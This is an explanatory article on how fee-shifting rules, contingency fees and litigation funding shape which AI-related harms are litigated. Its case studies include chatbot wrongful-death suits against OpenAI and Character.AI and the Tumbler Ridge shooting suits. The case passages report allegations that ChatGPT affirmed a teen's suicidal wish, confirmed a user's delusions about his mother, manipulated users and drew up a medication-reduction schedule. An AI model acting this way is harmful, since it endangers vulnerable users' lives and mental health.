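# How litigation funding and fee-shifting rules decide which AI harms reach court

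## What it takes for a harm to become a lawsuit

Civil liability law requires a person or company that wrongfully harms someone to pay for the damage. It relies mostly on injured people to bring cases themselves. They have to find a lawyer, gather evidence, file a claim and pursue it for months or years, and nearly all of this costs money long before any compensation arrives. Some legal systems let the winner collect its legal costs from the loser, and fee-shifting rules determine when this happens. Litigation funding is the business of paying for other people's cases in return for a share of the proceeds. These arrangements strongly influence which harms reach court.

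Lawmakers and scholars have argued much more about what AI companies should be liable for than about who would pay to enforce that liability. Yet a person can have a valid claim against the maker or user of an AI system and never file it, because the case would cost more than it is likely to bring in. *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell, 2003) gives a rough sense of the threshold. At $250 an hour, about the average rate for a law-firm partner at the time, twenty hours of work comes to $5,000. Someone who has lost $2,000 and is certain to win would lose money by suing, unless somebody else pays the lawyer.

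### Who pays, and who carries the risk

Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. *Civil Rights Attorney's Fees Awards Act of 1976* (2025), a case comment in the Harvard Law Review, explains that US federal courts depart from this rule only where a statute expressly allows them to.

Under the loser-pays rule, also called the English rule, the losing side pays all or part of the winner's legal costs. England's civil procedure rules make this the general rule, but the judge can order something else. The judge allows only reasonable costs and, on the usual basis of assessment, only costs in proportion to what is at stake. The costs that a losing claimant owes the winner are called adverse costs.

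Under one-way fee-shifting, a losing defendant pays the claimant's lawyers, but a losing claimant normally does not pay the defendant's. England has a version of this rule for personal injury cases. A winning defendant can usually enforce a costs order only up to the amount the claimant received in the case, so a claimant who lost outright usually pays nothing. The claimant loses this protection if the court throws the case out as groundless or finds the claim fundamentally dishonest, among other exceptions. The rule does not cover claims purely for lost money.

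A 1976 US statute lets courts award a reasonable fee to the "prevailing party" in civil rights suits, so whether plaintiffs recover their lawyers' fees can depend on what "prevailing" means. In *Lackey v. Stinnie*, Virginia drivers challenged a law that automatically suspended their licences when they failed to pay court debts. A judge found that they would probably win and blocked the law while the case went on. The state official in charge of licensing then urged lawmakers to repeal it, partly because that would end the suit and the legal bills, and they did. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that the drivers could not collect their lawyers' fees because no court had conclusively resolved the claim, although ten federal appeals courts had been willing to award fees in such cases. A public body that dropped a contested algorithm shortly before judgment could presumably avoid paying the fees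 in the same way.

Fee-shifting rules determine who owes what when a case ends, but someone has to fund the case until then. A contingency fee is a lawyer's fee that the client owes only if the case succeeds, usually a share of the money recovered. The lawyer in effect lends the client the cost of the case and writes off the loan if the case fails. In third-party funding, an outside investor pays for the case in return for a share of the recovery and gets nothing if there is none.

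People can also pool their claims in a class action, in which one representative sues for many people with similar claims. An opt-out suit covers everyone affected except those who leave, and an opt-in suit covers only those who join.

Pooling matters most for diffuse harm, which is spread across so many people that each loses too little to sue alone. When a harm is novel, the chance of winning is low or unknown because no court has yet settled whether anyone is liable for it. An AI system can easily cause harm that is both diffuse and novel by costing millions of people a few dollars each in a way that no existing case covers.

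### The arithmetic of filing

Let p be the claimant's chance of winning, D the damages the claimant could collect if they won, c the claimant's legal costs and k the defendant's. D may be close to zero, however bad the injury, if the defendant is judgment-proof, meaning it doesn't have enough money or insurance to pay.

This calculation ignores settlement and assumes the claimant cares only about the average outcome. Under the American rule, the claimant pays legal fees c, win or lose, and collects damages D with probability p, so suing is worthwhile if pD > c. Under full loser-pays, a winning claimant pays no legal fees and a losing one pays both their own and the defendant's, c + k, so suing is worthwhile if pD > (1 − p)(c + k). Under one-way fee-shifting, a losing claimant doesn't pay the defendant's fees, so the condition becomes pD > (1 − p)c.

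Suppose two claims each cost $50,000 per side to fight. The stronger one has a 60% chance of winning $100,000, and the weaker one has a 30% chance of winning $200,000. Before costs, both are worth $60,000 on average.

| Rule | Suing pays if | p = 0.6, D = $100,000 | p = 0.3, D = $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rule | pD > c | +$10,000 | +$10,000 |
| Loser-pays | pD > (1 − p)(c + k) | +$20,000 | −$10,000 |
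| One-way fee-shifting | pD > (1 − p)c | +$40,000 | +$25,000 |

The American rule treats the two claims alike. A loser-pays rule doubles the value of the stronger claim, because the claimant has only a 40% chance of owing $100,000. It makes the weaker one not worth bringing, because the chance of owing that amount is 70%.

Loser-pays gives the claimant a lower expected bill than the American rule when (1 − p)(c + k) < c, which rearranges to p > k/(c + k). This comparison goes back to *Suit, Settlement, and Trial* (Shavell, 1982), which analysed the American and British systems alongside two others, one favouring claimants and one favouring defendants. If both sides spend the same, loser-pays is better for the claimant when p is above one half. It therefore encourages claims that will probably win and deters uncertain ones, and a harm that no court has ruled on is uncertain almost by definition.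 A very large harm may still be worth suing over at long odds, but D does not appear in the formula, so the size of the harm does not affect which rule is better for the claimant.

Loser-pays is less favorable to claimants when the company they are suing can outspend them. If the claimant spends $50,000 and the company spends $450,000, the crossover moves to 0.9, so loser-pays helps only claimants with a better than 90% chance of winning. Courts reduce the amount at stake by trimming the winner's bill. If the loser always pays half of what the winner spent, the weaker claim in the table goes from −$10,000 to zero, but the crossover stays the same. To lower it, a court has to cut the larger bill by a greater proportion than the smaller one.

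Few injured people can advance $50,000, so whether a claim is brought often depends on whether a lawyer will take it. A contingency lawyer who receives a share f of the recovery and bears all the costs will accept the case only if pfD > c. If f is one third, each of the two claims offers the lawyer an expected $20,000 for $50,000 of work. A sensible lawyer would turn both down, even though a client who could fund either claim would expect to gain from bringing it under the American rule. For the lawyer to come out ahead, damages must exceed $250,000 at p = 0.6, or $500,000 at p = 0.3. Shavell argues that contingency lawyers generally take fewer cases than would be best for lawyer and client together, because they bear the whole cost and receive only a fraction of the gain. They also have reason to settle sooner than the client would like. An outside funder makes much the same calculation,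 and in a loser-pays country must also consider the risk of paying the defendant's costs if the case fails.

A negative-value claim is one that costs more to bring than it can be expected to recover. A class action can combine many such claims into one suit worth bringing. If N people have lost d each, the lawyer's expected fee is pfNd, where p is the chance of winning and f is the lawyer's share of the recovery. The lawyer compares that fee with the cost of the suit. Suppose an automated billing system has overcharged two million customers by $20 each, the chance of winning is 30%, the lawyer's share is a quarter and the suit costs $2 million. The expected fee is $3 million, so the case goes ahead. With fewer than about 1.3 million customers, the expected fee would not cover the cost. If customers had to opt in and only one in a hundred did, the expected fee would be $30,000 and no lawyer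 would take the case. The court must also let the claims proceed together, which is harder to obtain when an AI system has treated each person differently.

Most cases never reach trial, and Shavell put the share that settle at about 98%. The formulas still matter, because defendants pay mainly when they believe the claimant would otherwise go on. Claimants who would not go to trial can sometimes win a settlement by bluffing. In one of Shavell's examples, 90 of every 100 claimants have lost 100 each and the other ten have lost 20 each. A trial costs each claimant 30 and the defendant 25, so the ten would never go to trial. But a defendant who cannot tell the two groups apart does better to offer everyone 70 than to refuse and fight the ninety, which would cost an average of 112.5 across all 100 claimants. Once bluffers make up more than 44% of claimants, the defendant does better to offer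 nothing.

Loser-pays can also make settlement harder when the two sides disagree about the odds, as they might well over a new technology. Suppose the claimant sees an 80% chance of winning $100,000, while the defendant puts the claimant's chance at 30%. The claimant's costs are $50,000 and the defendant's are $40,000. Under the American rule, the claimant would accept anything above $30,000 and the defendant would pay up to $70,000, so they have plenty of room to settle. Under loser-pays, they have none, because the claimant would hold out for $62,000 and the defendant would stop at $57,000, each expecting that the other will probably have to pay both sides' costs.

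### What risk aversion changes

Average outcomes are a reasonable guide for a law firm or an investor with a hundred cases, but a poor one for a person with a single case. Suppose someone with $150,000 is bringing the stronger claim, and that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to them however much they have, which is a common textbook assumption. Under the American rule they end up with either $200,000 or $100,000. That gamble is worth about $151,600 to them, slightly more than the $150,000 they keep if they don't sue. Under loser-pays they end up with either $250,000 or $50,000. The average outcome is higher, but the gamble is worth only about $131,300 to them, so they don't sue.

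Loser-pays rules favour strong cases only when the claimant can afford to lose. One-way fee-shifting avoids this problem because a losing claimant owes, at worst, their own legal bill. Contingency fees and outside funding help by moving the risk to someone who can spread it, which is much of what clients get in return for giving up a third of any money they win.

Risk aversion also pushes both sides towards settlement, because they dislike a larger gamble, and this may cancel out the effect of disagreement. Shavell leaves the net effect open but is firmer that loser-pays makes both sides spend more, because each hopes the other will pay for an extra hour of work and because the fees are now also at stake. With a $100,000 claim and fees of $80,000 a side, the gap between winning and losing is $100,000 under the American rule and $260,000 under loser-pays. Higher spending then deters more claimants.

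For novel harms, the claimant may not know p, the probability of winning. The first person to sue has to pay for a case to find out. A win improves the odds for everyone who sues later, but a lone claimant isn't paid for that benefit. This is one instance of the wider gap between private and social reasons to sue that *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit* (Shavell, 1982) examines. A lawyer with several hundred similar clients gets some of the benefit, and so may be willing to lose money on a test case that no single client would pay for.

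### Why claims about AI cost more to prove

The cost of litigating, c, tends to be high in AI cases, and that alone can keep a good claim out of court. A provable claim for $100,000 is well worth bringing if it costs $30,000 to litigate. If it costs $200,000, the same claim has negative value under the American rule.

Part of the extra cost is for experts, who have to test the system and explain in court why it produced the output it did. The defendant will hire its own experts to dispute this. The defendant also holds most of the evidence, and may regard the workings of the system as a trade secret and fight every request for access. Other firms often hold the rest. For example, one company trains a general model, another adapts it for medical use, a hospital buys the result and a doctor relies on it. The claimant may then have to pursue documents from firms that are not parties to the case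 before knowing which of them was at fault.

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), written to support a proposed AI liability law that the Commission has since withdrawn, gives the example of a city-cleaning robot that fails to notice a colourful pram in front of a similarly patterned advertisement, runs into it and injures the baby. The robot's vision software may have misread the scene. The software supplier may have failed to provide an update, or the cleaning company may have failed to install it. The employee monitoring the fleet remotely may have missed the problem, or an outsider may have tampered with the sensors. To win a claim based on fault, the family has to show who did something wrong and that this caused the collision. An expert with full access to the robot's logs might rule out some of the explanations but still be unable to clearly link any one input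 to the crash.

The assessment forecast that victims' spending on legal and technical expertise would rise in AI cases in nearly every country it covered, often by more than 100%. For Austria, it estimated that lawyers' fees would rise by between about €6,500 and €58,000. Legal experts made these forecasts when the European Commission knew of no court cases that raised the problem, and the wide range suggests they were very unsure. An increase is easier to believe than the specific amounts. The Commission wrote in the proposed law that opacity and complexity could make it "prohibitively expensive" for victims to identify the liable person and prove their case. It saw an exception where a human makes the final decision on an AI system's advice. If a doctor accepts a suggested diagnosis, for example, the claimant can sue over the doctor's conduct without having to explain the software.

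Defendants also bear some of the cost of proof. In American discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents from the other, the side that receives a request generally pays to comply with it. An AI company may have to search years of internal messages and test results, and some companies will settle to avoid that. This gives American claimants bargaining power that the simple formulas leave out.

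Full loser-pays can make a claim worth bringing despite high costs of proof. If the $100,000 claim costs each side $200,000 and has a 90% chance of success, the claimant expects to lose $110,000 under the American rule and to gain $50,000 under full loser-pays. But the English rules let a judge disallow costs that are out of proportion to the matter, even if the claimant had to incur them. Complexity and public importance count in the claimant's favour, but someone with a $200,000 bill on a $100,000 claim still can't count on recovering it, and has to decide whether to hire the experts long before the judge rules on costs.

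## Deaths and injuries linked to chatbots: contingency fees in the United States

Some US law firms pay for those experts themselves when a chatbot user has died or been seriously harmed. On 1 December 2026, 33 suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were proceeding together in a San Francisco court. Firms that bring such cases usually work for a contingency fee, so a family that loses owes them no fee. Under the American rule, the family doesn't have to pay OpenAI's legal fees either, though it may have to cover some smaller court costs. Because the firms bear most of the financial risk, they largely decide which deaths and injuries become lawsuits.

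### How the suits came about

The first of these cases was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide less than a year after he began using Character.AI, an app for talking with AI-generated characters. In October 2024 she sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Her central allegation, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn, was that her son became addicted to the app and his mental health collapsed as a result.

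Two organisations brought the case for her. The Social Media Victims Law Center is a law firm that opened in 2021 to sue social media companies over harm to young people's mental health. Tech Justice Law, then called the Tech Justice Law Project, is a non-profit that litigates and campaigns over harmful technology. They say in a memorandum attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) that they had been investigating chatbot harms since July 2024.

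In the summer of 2025 Tech Justice Law began preparing the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, building largely on what it had learned from the Character.AI case. It then partnered with Edelson, a firm with a long record of privacy suits against technology companies. On 26 August 2025 they filed *Raine v. OpenAI* for the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16. Tech Justice Law later left the case to Edelson. On 6 November Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits, one of them also with the Lanier Law Firm. Four were over deaths by suicide, and three were for survivors who said that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative.

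Tech Justice Law did early work that a firm investing its own money might have put off. A non-profit can spend donations on a case that will probably lose, if a win would help other people. This partly solves the problem that the first person to sue over a novel harm isn't paid for improving everyone else's odds. Tech Justice Law also represents clients far from where American firms usually work. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, lost his 15-year-old son in April 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the family waited three months for news from local investigators, and that Habib eventually reached American lawyers including Meetali Jain, who founded Tech Justice Law. The non-profit also brings in new firms. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced that it had filed two of its October suits with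 McKool Smith, a commercial trial firm. Working with an experienced partner presumably makes a first case of this kind cheaper for such a firm.

By then other firms were competing for clients. Edelson says it represents dozens of families in suits against AI companies, including some from the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, and offers free consultations to anyone whom a chatbot may have harmed. Lieff Cabraser, whose partner Lexi Hazam helps lead the national litigation against social media companies, invites similar enquiries in *AI Chatbot Dangers*. Two firms filed separate suits over the same two deaths. A former technology worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his delusions about her. Edelson sued on behalf of the bank that administers her estate. About three weeks later, according to The Answer San Diego's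 *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Hagens Berman sued on behalf of Soelberg's estate.

### What the courts have decided

In May 2025, the judge in *Garcia* refused to dismiss the main claims, a ruling that encouraged these firms more than any other. Garcia relied partly on strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can have to pay damages for a defective product even if nobody proves it was careless. Character.AI argued that its chatbot was a service, which that law would not cover. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design, but not to the extent that they concerned ideas or expressions within it, according to the passage quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

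Character.AI also argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive what the chatbot wrote. The judge let the company raise that right on their behalf, but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. She kept the two founders and Google in the case. According to Tech Justice Law, Garcia had alleged in enough detail that Google gave the company significant help and knew about the dangers. Google's presence in the case matters a lot to a contingency firm, because Google can pay a judgment even if the start-up runs out of money.

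Garcia's case never reached a jury because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. No appeals court had reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind judges in California. Other courts have split on the same question in suits against social media companies. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts a California judge who found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product" with a federal judge who examined each feature of the platforms separately.

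In California, the lawyers behind the November suits asked that one judge handle their seven cases together with *Raine*. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court granted the request and coordinated twelve suits as proceeding No. 5431, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. In a coordinated proceeding, each client keeps a separate claim but the lawyers share the preparation. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and the Adams estate's bank, both Edelson clients, opposed it. The order froze all the cases until a new judge took over, so *Raine*, the oldest, lost some of its head start. OpenAI gained time and could expect its employees to testify once instead of in a dozen suits.

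Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding. In August 2026 he approved four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, and told them to avoid duplicating work, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December the number of suits had grown from twelve to 33, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question. OpenAI says it is a service, and if Schulman agrees, the families will lose their strict liability claims and have to prove negligence, which costs more and is less likely to succeed. The Hagens Berman suit is going ahead separately. In April a federal judge declined to pause it, because the state proceeding would not resolve all its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

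### The law firm as an investor

A contingency firm commits money to a case years before it knows the result. The client usually agrees to pay about a third of any recovery, often rising to 40% if the case goes to trial. The firm also takes from the recovery what it spent on experts and court reporters.

Lawsuits over chatbot deaths are expensive to prepare. In their memorandum, the lawyers behind the November suits estimated that preparing eight cases for trial would require depositions (recorded interviews under oath) of at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. If each deposition costs $20,000 and each expert charges $150,000, the total is about $3.5 million, excluding the cost of searching terabytes of documents and the lawyers' time.

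Very few single claims could justify that, so a firm spreads the cost over many clients and spends the money in stages. The following figures are all assumed:

- The firm first spends $500,000 on a test case and has a 40% chance of getting past the company's motion to dismiss.
- If it gets past, the firm signs up 40 clients. Work that serves all of them costs $6.5 million, and each client's own case costs another $300,000.
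- The company then settles with everyone with a probability of 60%, for an average of $3 million each. Otherwise the firm receives nothing.
- The fee is one third and has to cover all the firm's costs. In practice the firm would also recover its expenses after a win, so the real figures would be somewhat better.

If the test case survives, each client brings an expected fee of $600,000 and costs $300,000. Forty clients therefore bring in $12 million more than their individual cases cost, which leaves $5.5 million after the firm pays for the shared work. The test case has a 40% chance of surviving, and the firm spends $500,000 to find out whether it does, so the venture is worth an expected $1.7 million.

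If the firm had to commit to all 40 clients before the first ruling, its chance of success would be 24%. It would expect fees of $9.6 million on costs of $19 million and would turn the clients away. A ruling on a motion to dismiss can therefore determine whether a firm takes the cases, even though it awards no money. *Garcia* gave later firms such a ruling at no cost to them. Even after a good ruling, a single family's case would not be financially viable, because its lawyer would spend $6.8 million to earn an expected $600,000. A firm needs 22 clients to cover the cost of the shared work.

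The same legal questions decide all 40 clients' cases, so having that many clients does not make the firm safe. In this example, the firm has a 16% chance of getting past the motion to dismiss, spending the full $19 million and earning nothing. Only a firm with other kinds of work, or a very tolerant lender, can survive that loss. Edelson has copyright, privacy and consumer cases as well as chatbot cases.

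Firms that arrive later can copy the early firm's arguments and sign their own clients. Judges in large coordinated proceedings often address this by requiring every firm to give a small share of its recovery to the lawyers who did the common work, so a place among the lead lawyers can be valuable. Going first also brings publicity, which attracts clients. Edelson (2026) presents its early start in AI cases, before the field was crowded, as a deliberate strategy.

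### What gets through, and what doesn't

The size of the injury matters most. The table keeps the same assumptions and changes only the average settlement.

| Average settlement | Expected fee per client | After the client's own costs | 40 clients, after shared costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000,000 | $600,000 | +$300,000 | +$5.5 million |
| $1,500,000 | $300,000 | $0 | −$6.5 million |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | −$240,000 | −$16.1 million |

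Each additional client adds to the firm's profit at $3 million per client, but adds to its loss at $300,000. Grouping the smaller claims therefore helps only if the firm can also avoid preparing each one separately. An investor who received bad advice or a student who missed a term because of a delusion might have a good claim for $300,000 and find no specialist firm willing to take it on this basis.

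The actual suits mostly fit this pattern. Five of the first eight California cases concerned a death. A newer suit, filed in October 2026, alleges that a woman with epilepsy died after ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. But survivors have also sued, including McKool Smith's two clients, who allege months of manipulation and psychosis. Once a firm has committed to the shared work for the death cases, a survivor's case only has to cover its own costs. In the example, this requires an average settlement above $1.5 million, compared with about $2.3 million if all 40 clients also have to pay for the shared work. Less severe injuries can therefore reach court alongside deaths if they involve the same product and raise the same issues.

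Chatbot cases also have unusually good evidence, because the family may be able to read every message on the dead person's account. Courthouse News reported that the Raines' complaint drew on several months of Adam's conversations, in which ChatGPT allegedly went from helping with homework to affirming his wish to die. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that Habib counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three of his son's sessions. The logs don't prove that the conversations caused the death, and OpenAI can argue that the person was already ill, but a lawyer can use them to judge a case in a few days for very little money. Someone whom an automated system turned down for a loan has no such transcript to show a lawyer.

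The defendant also has to be able to pay. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million in insurance for AI risks, according to people familiar with its policy, although another source put the amount much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting aside money from investors to cover claims. Either way, it is a far better target than a small company that adapts a free model and sells it as a companion app. If that app did the same harm, a contingency firm would have little reason to sue unless it could also name a richer company as a defendant, as Garcia's lawyers did with Google.

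Lawyers had already paid to develop part of the legal theory in suits against social media companies. They had spent years arguing that the companies were liable for features that keep young people online, whatever other users posted there. Claims about design help them avoid Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what third parties publish. Courts have since rejected that defence for chatbots, and the social media suits had led to $375 million in verdicts, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). The November suits make similar arguments about ChatGPT's memory, its human mannerisms and its tendency to agree with the user. When a harm doesn't resemble an earlier mass injury case, a firm can reuse much less existing legal work.

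The claims that contingency firms pass over are easier to see in suits by states, which don't need a client whose damages will pay for the case. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, and their complaints include poor tax advice and damage to people's critical thinking (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Contingency firms also can't collect a fee on a disaster that hasn't happened. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue over a catastrophic AI risk in advance.

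AI may change these sums. If it cut the cost of preparing each client's case from $300,000 to $100,000, the lowest settlement that covers it would fall from $1.5 million to $500,000. PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026) describes plaintiffs' firms that already use AI to find the cases most likely to bring a large jury award. That could just as well concentrate their money on the gravest injuries as extend it to smaller claims.

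### Borrowed money

Most American states forbid nonlawyers to own a law firm or take a share of its fees, so contingency firms often get outside money as loans. The lender estimates the fees that all the firm's cases will bring in and advances part of that amount, secured by those fees. Unlike the funder of a single case, the lender can generally still demand repayment when one of the firm's cases fails.

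These loans suit quick, predictable cases. If a firm borrows $5 million at an assumed 18% a year and pays nothing back for six years, it will owe about $13.5 million. In Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Litigation Funder*, Shellist, speaking from an underwriter's standpoint, suspects that the social media suits will take five to eight years to settle fully. Before he lends, he wants to see which theories are winning and whether settlements are taking shape. That is sensible for a lender, but it makes money hardest to get when nobody yet knows whether courts will recognize a harm as grounds for liability.

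Nobody has a complete figure for the market's size, because lenders rarely have to publish their deals. Westfleet Advisors, which arranges funding for litigants, counted 42 funders of American commercial litigation in 2024, with about $16.1 billion under management and $2.3 billion of new commitments that year. In August 2026 the investment manager Aperture expanded its litigation business to $1 billion, mostly for direct loans to plaintiffs' firms, according to Law360's *Aperture Expands Litigation Finance Platform To $1B*. Another funder, Litigation Capital Management, stopped backing new cases that autumn. Law360's *Litigation Funders' Retreat Signals Shift To Private Credit* suggests that investors may be changing how they finance claims more than they are losing interest in them.

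No outside funder is publicly known to back lawsuits over AI injuries. That is weak evidence that none does, because a law firm can borrow against all its cases at once and usually doesn't have to tell the court or the defendant.

### The fight over funding and fees

In September 2026 a coalition that included Amazon, Walmart, the insurer Chubb and the AI developer Anthropic asked the federal judiciary for stricter disclosure rules for litigation funding, arguing that funders operate "in the shadows", as reported in Law360's *Big Biz Coalition Backs Litigation Funding Disclosure Rule*. Supporters say that judges need to know who the investors are to spot a conflict of interest or an investor who is blocking a settlement. They also point out that defendants in federal court must already hand over any insurance policy that might pay the judgment. Funders reply that the money has no bearing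 on whether a claim is true, and that a defendant who can see the plaintiff's budget will know how long to drag the case out.

The objection about budgets is strong in a case like *Raine*, where OpenAI can outlast almost any opponent. It is much weaker against a rule under which only the judge learns who the funder is and what it controls. Such a rule would address most of the worry about hidden influence and give the defendant little help in planning to outlast the plaintiff.

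In November 2026, dozens of local chambers of commerce and large companies were still urging Congress to pass a disclosure bill for litigation funders with foreign investors, presenting it as a matter of national security, according to Law360's *Biz Coalition Pushes For Litigation Funding Disclosure Bill*. At the state level, Wisconsin has required parties to disclose funding agreements since 2018. Ohio passed a law in 2026 that involves its attorney general in reviewing funding contracts but falls well short of requiring general disclosure in court, according to Fisher (2026), *New Ohio law has AG reviewing litigation-funding contracts*.

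These bills respond to a complaint about the quality of mass claims. Winston & Strawn warns that cheap AI analysis could help funders find huge numbers of claimants, and quotes a law professor's view that the quality of the claims "has little to do with how cases are ultimately resolved". In this view, law firms advertise for as many clients as possible and rely on numbers to force a settlement. Winston & Strawn was writing for companies that are often sued, but its worry fits the example above, where every extra client at $3 million adds to the profit. However, the first eight ChatGPT suits were individual complaints about named people, and OpenAI can check each one against its own records of the conversations.

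The Tackling Predatory Litigation Funding Act, which Senator Thom Tillis introduced in 2025, would have gone further by taxing funders' profits at 40.8%. Supporters argued that foreign investors often escape American tax on lawsuit proceeds and that funding encourages weak claims. Opponents answered that companies can deduct their own legal bills as a business expense, so the tax would give defendants a further advantage. Senate Republicans put a version into that year's budget bill, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong there, and the bill became law without it in July 2025.

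One clause in the original bill would have been especially harmful to novel claims because it barred funders from deducting losses from gains. Suppose a funder puts $1 million into each of ten risky cases. Seven fail and the other three return $5 million each, for an overall profit of $5 million. The tax would apply to the $12 million gained on the three winners and come to $4.9 million, nearly all of the profit. A funder that made the same profit on ten safe cases with no losses would pay about $2 million.

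In October 2025 Uber proposed a measure for California's November 2026 ballot that would limit lawyers' fees in car accident cases by entitling clients to at least 75% of what they recovered. Uber argued that lawyers were taking too much of their clients' money and inflating claims. Lawyers' groups objected that Uber is often the defendant in these cases, and that with smaller fees lawyers would have to refuse clients whose cases were hard or expensive to prove.

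The measure did not cover chatbot cases, but car accident cases provide steady work for many contingency firms and help pay for riskier suits. In the worked example, a similar cap on chatbot cases that cut the fee from a third to a quarter would turn the expected gain of $5.5 million on 40 clients into a loss of $500,000. Clients would keep more of each settlement, but a firm that looked only at the expected return would not take their cases.

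## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: Canadian victims suing in California

The potential award in a contingency case may be far larger in one country than in another. Survivors of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, first sued OpenAI in Canada, but soon withdrew that case and sued in California.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to her former secondary school, where she killed five students and an education assistant before shooting herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

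Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that OpenAI's automated systems allegedly flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. OpenAI closed the account, but she opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the attack. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026), the company has said that it considered alerting the police but didn't. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting them.

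The two sides disagree about why OpenAI did not contact the police. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's safety team wanted to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but the company's leaders overruled the team. They allege a report would have exposed how many ChatGPT conversations concern violence, according to Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026). OpenAI denies that public relations played any part in the decision.

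The first plaintiffs were Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived three gunshots with a severe brain injury, and her mother and sister. They sued in the BC Supreme Court in March but later withdrew that suit. On 29 April, their Vancouver lawyers and the American firm Edelson filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco for them and other victims' families. Students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more on 2 September, bringing the total to 37. BC's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). On 21 September the province filed its own suit in the same court. All these cases are separate from the coordinated ChatGPT suits in California's state court.

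### What a family could expect in each place

The table compares the ordinary rules in the BC Supreme Court with those in a federal court applying California law. The figures for Canada's highest awards come from John Rice, one of the families' Vancouver lawyers, who was interviewed in *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (Mach, 2026).

| | British Columbia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Pain and suffering | At most about C$475,000 | No general ceiling |
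| Death of a child | Mainly the family's financial loss, usually very little | Also the loss of the child's love and companionship |
| Punitive damages | Largest Canadian award C$1.5 million | No fixed ceiling, but rarely more than nine times the compensation |
| Jury | Either side can ask, but the judge can refuse if the case is too complex | Either side can insist in a claim for damages |
| Questioning the company before trial | One representative for seven hours, unless the judge allows more | Ten witnesses for seven hours each, unless the judge changes the limit |
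| Contingency fee | Up to 40% for deaths and injuries outside road accidents, unless a court approves more | No fixed percentage limit in cases like these |
| If the claimant loses | Usually owes part of the winner's legal fees | Owes certain court costs, but not legal fees |

In three 1978 decisions, the Supreme Court of Canada capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000, a figure that has since risen with inflation. The court did not limit compensation for medical care or lost earnings. A child who needs care for life can therefore still recover millions of dollars in BC, so Gebala's claim could be worth bringing there.

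The parents of a child who died are in a much worse position. BC's Family Compensation Act lets close relatives claim for a wrongful death, but the courts have long read it as covering financial losses, and few parents depend on a 12-year-old's income. Rice told Mach that parents can recover "almost nothing" under the Act. His firm has also said that the children's estates can't sue OpenAI for damages in BC. The province's estates law does let an estate pursue some financial losses, but not the dead person's pain or lost future wages, so the estate of a child who died at the scene has little or nothing to claim.

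Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Rice pointed out that even ten times Canada's record punitive award would be only C$15 million, for a company that had raised more than US$100 billion in its latest funding round. CFJC Today's *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Jay Edelson, who leads the American side of the case, expects to ask a jury for more than US$1 billion. A jury might award that much, but the award would be hard to keep. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. Even with punitive damages at nine times the compensation, a US$1 billion total would require about US$100 million in compensation.

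To recover punitive damages from a company for an employee's misconduct, a California plaintiff must also show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in it, approved it or knowingly ignored the risk that the employee posed. This may explain why the September complaints newly allege that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, or someone under him decided not to call the police, and that Altman ratified the decision. OpenAI says that Lehane had no involvement.

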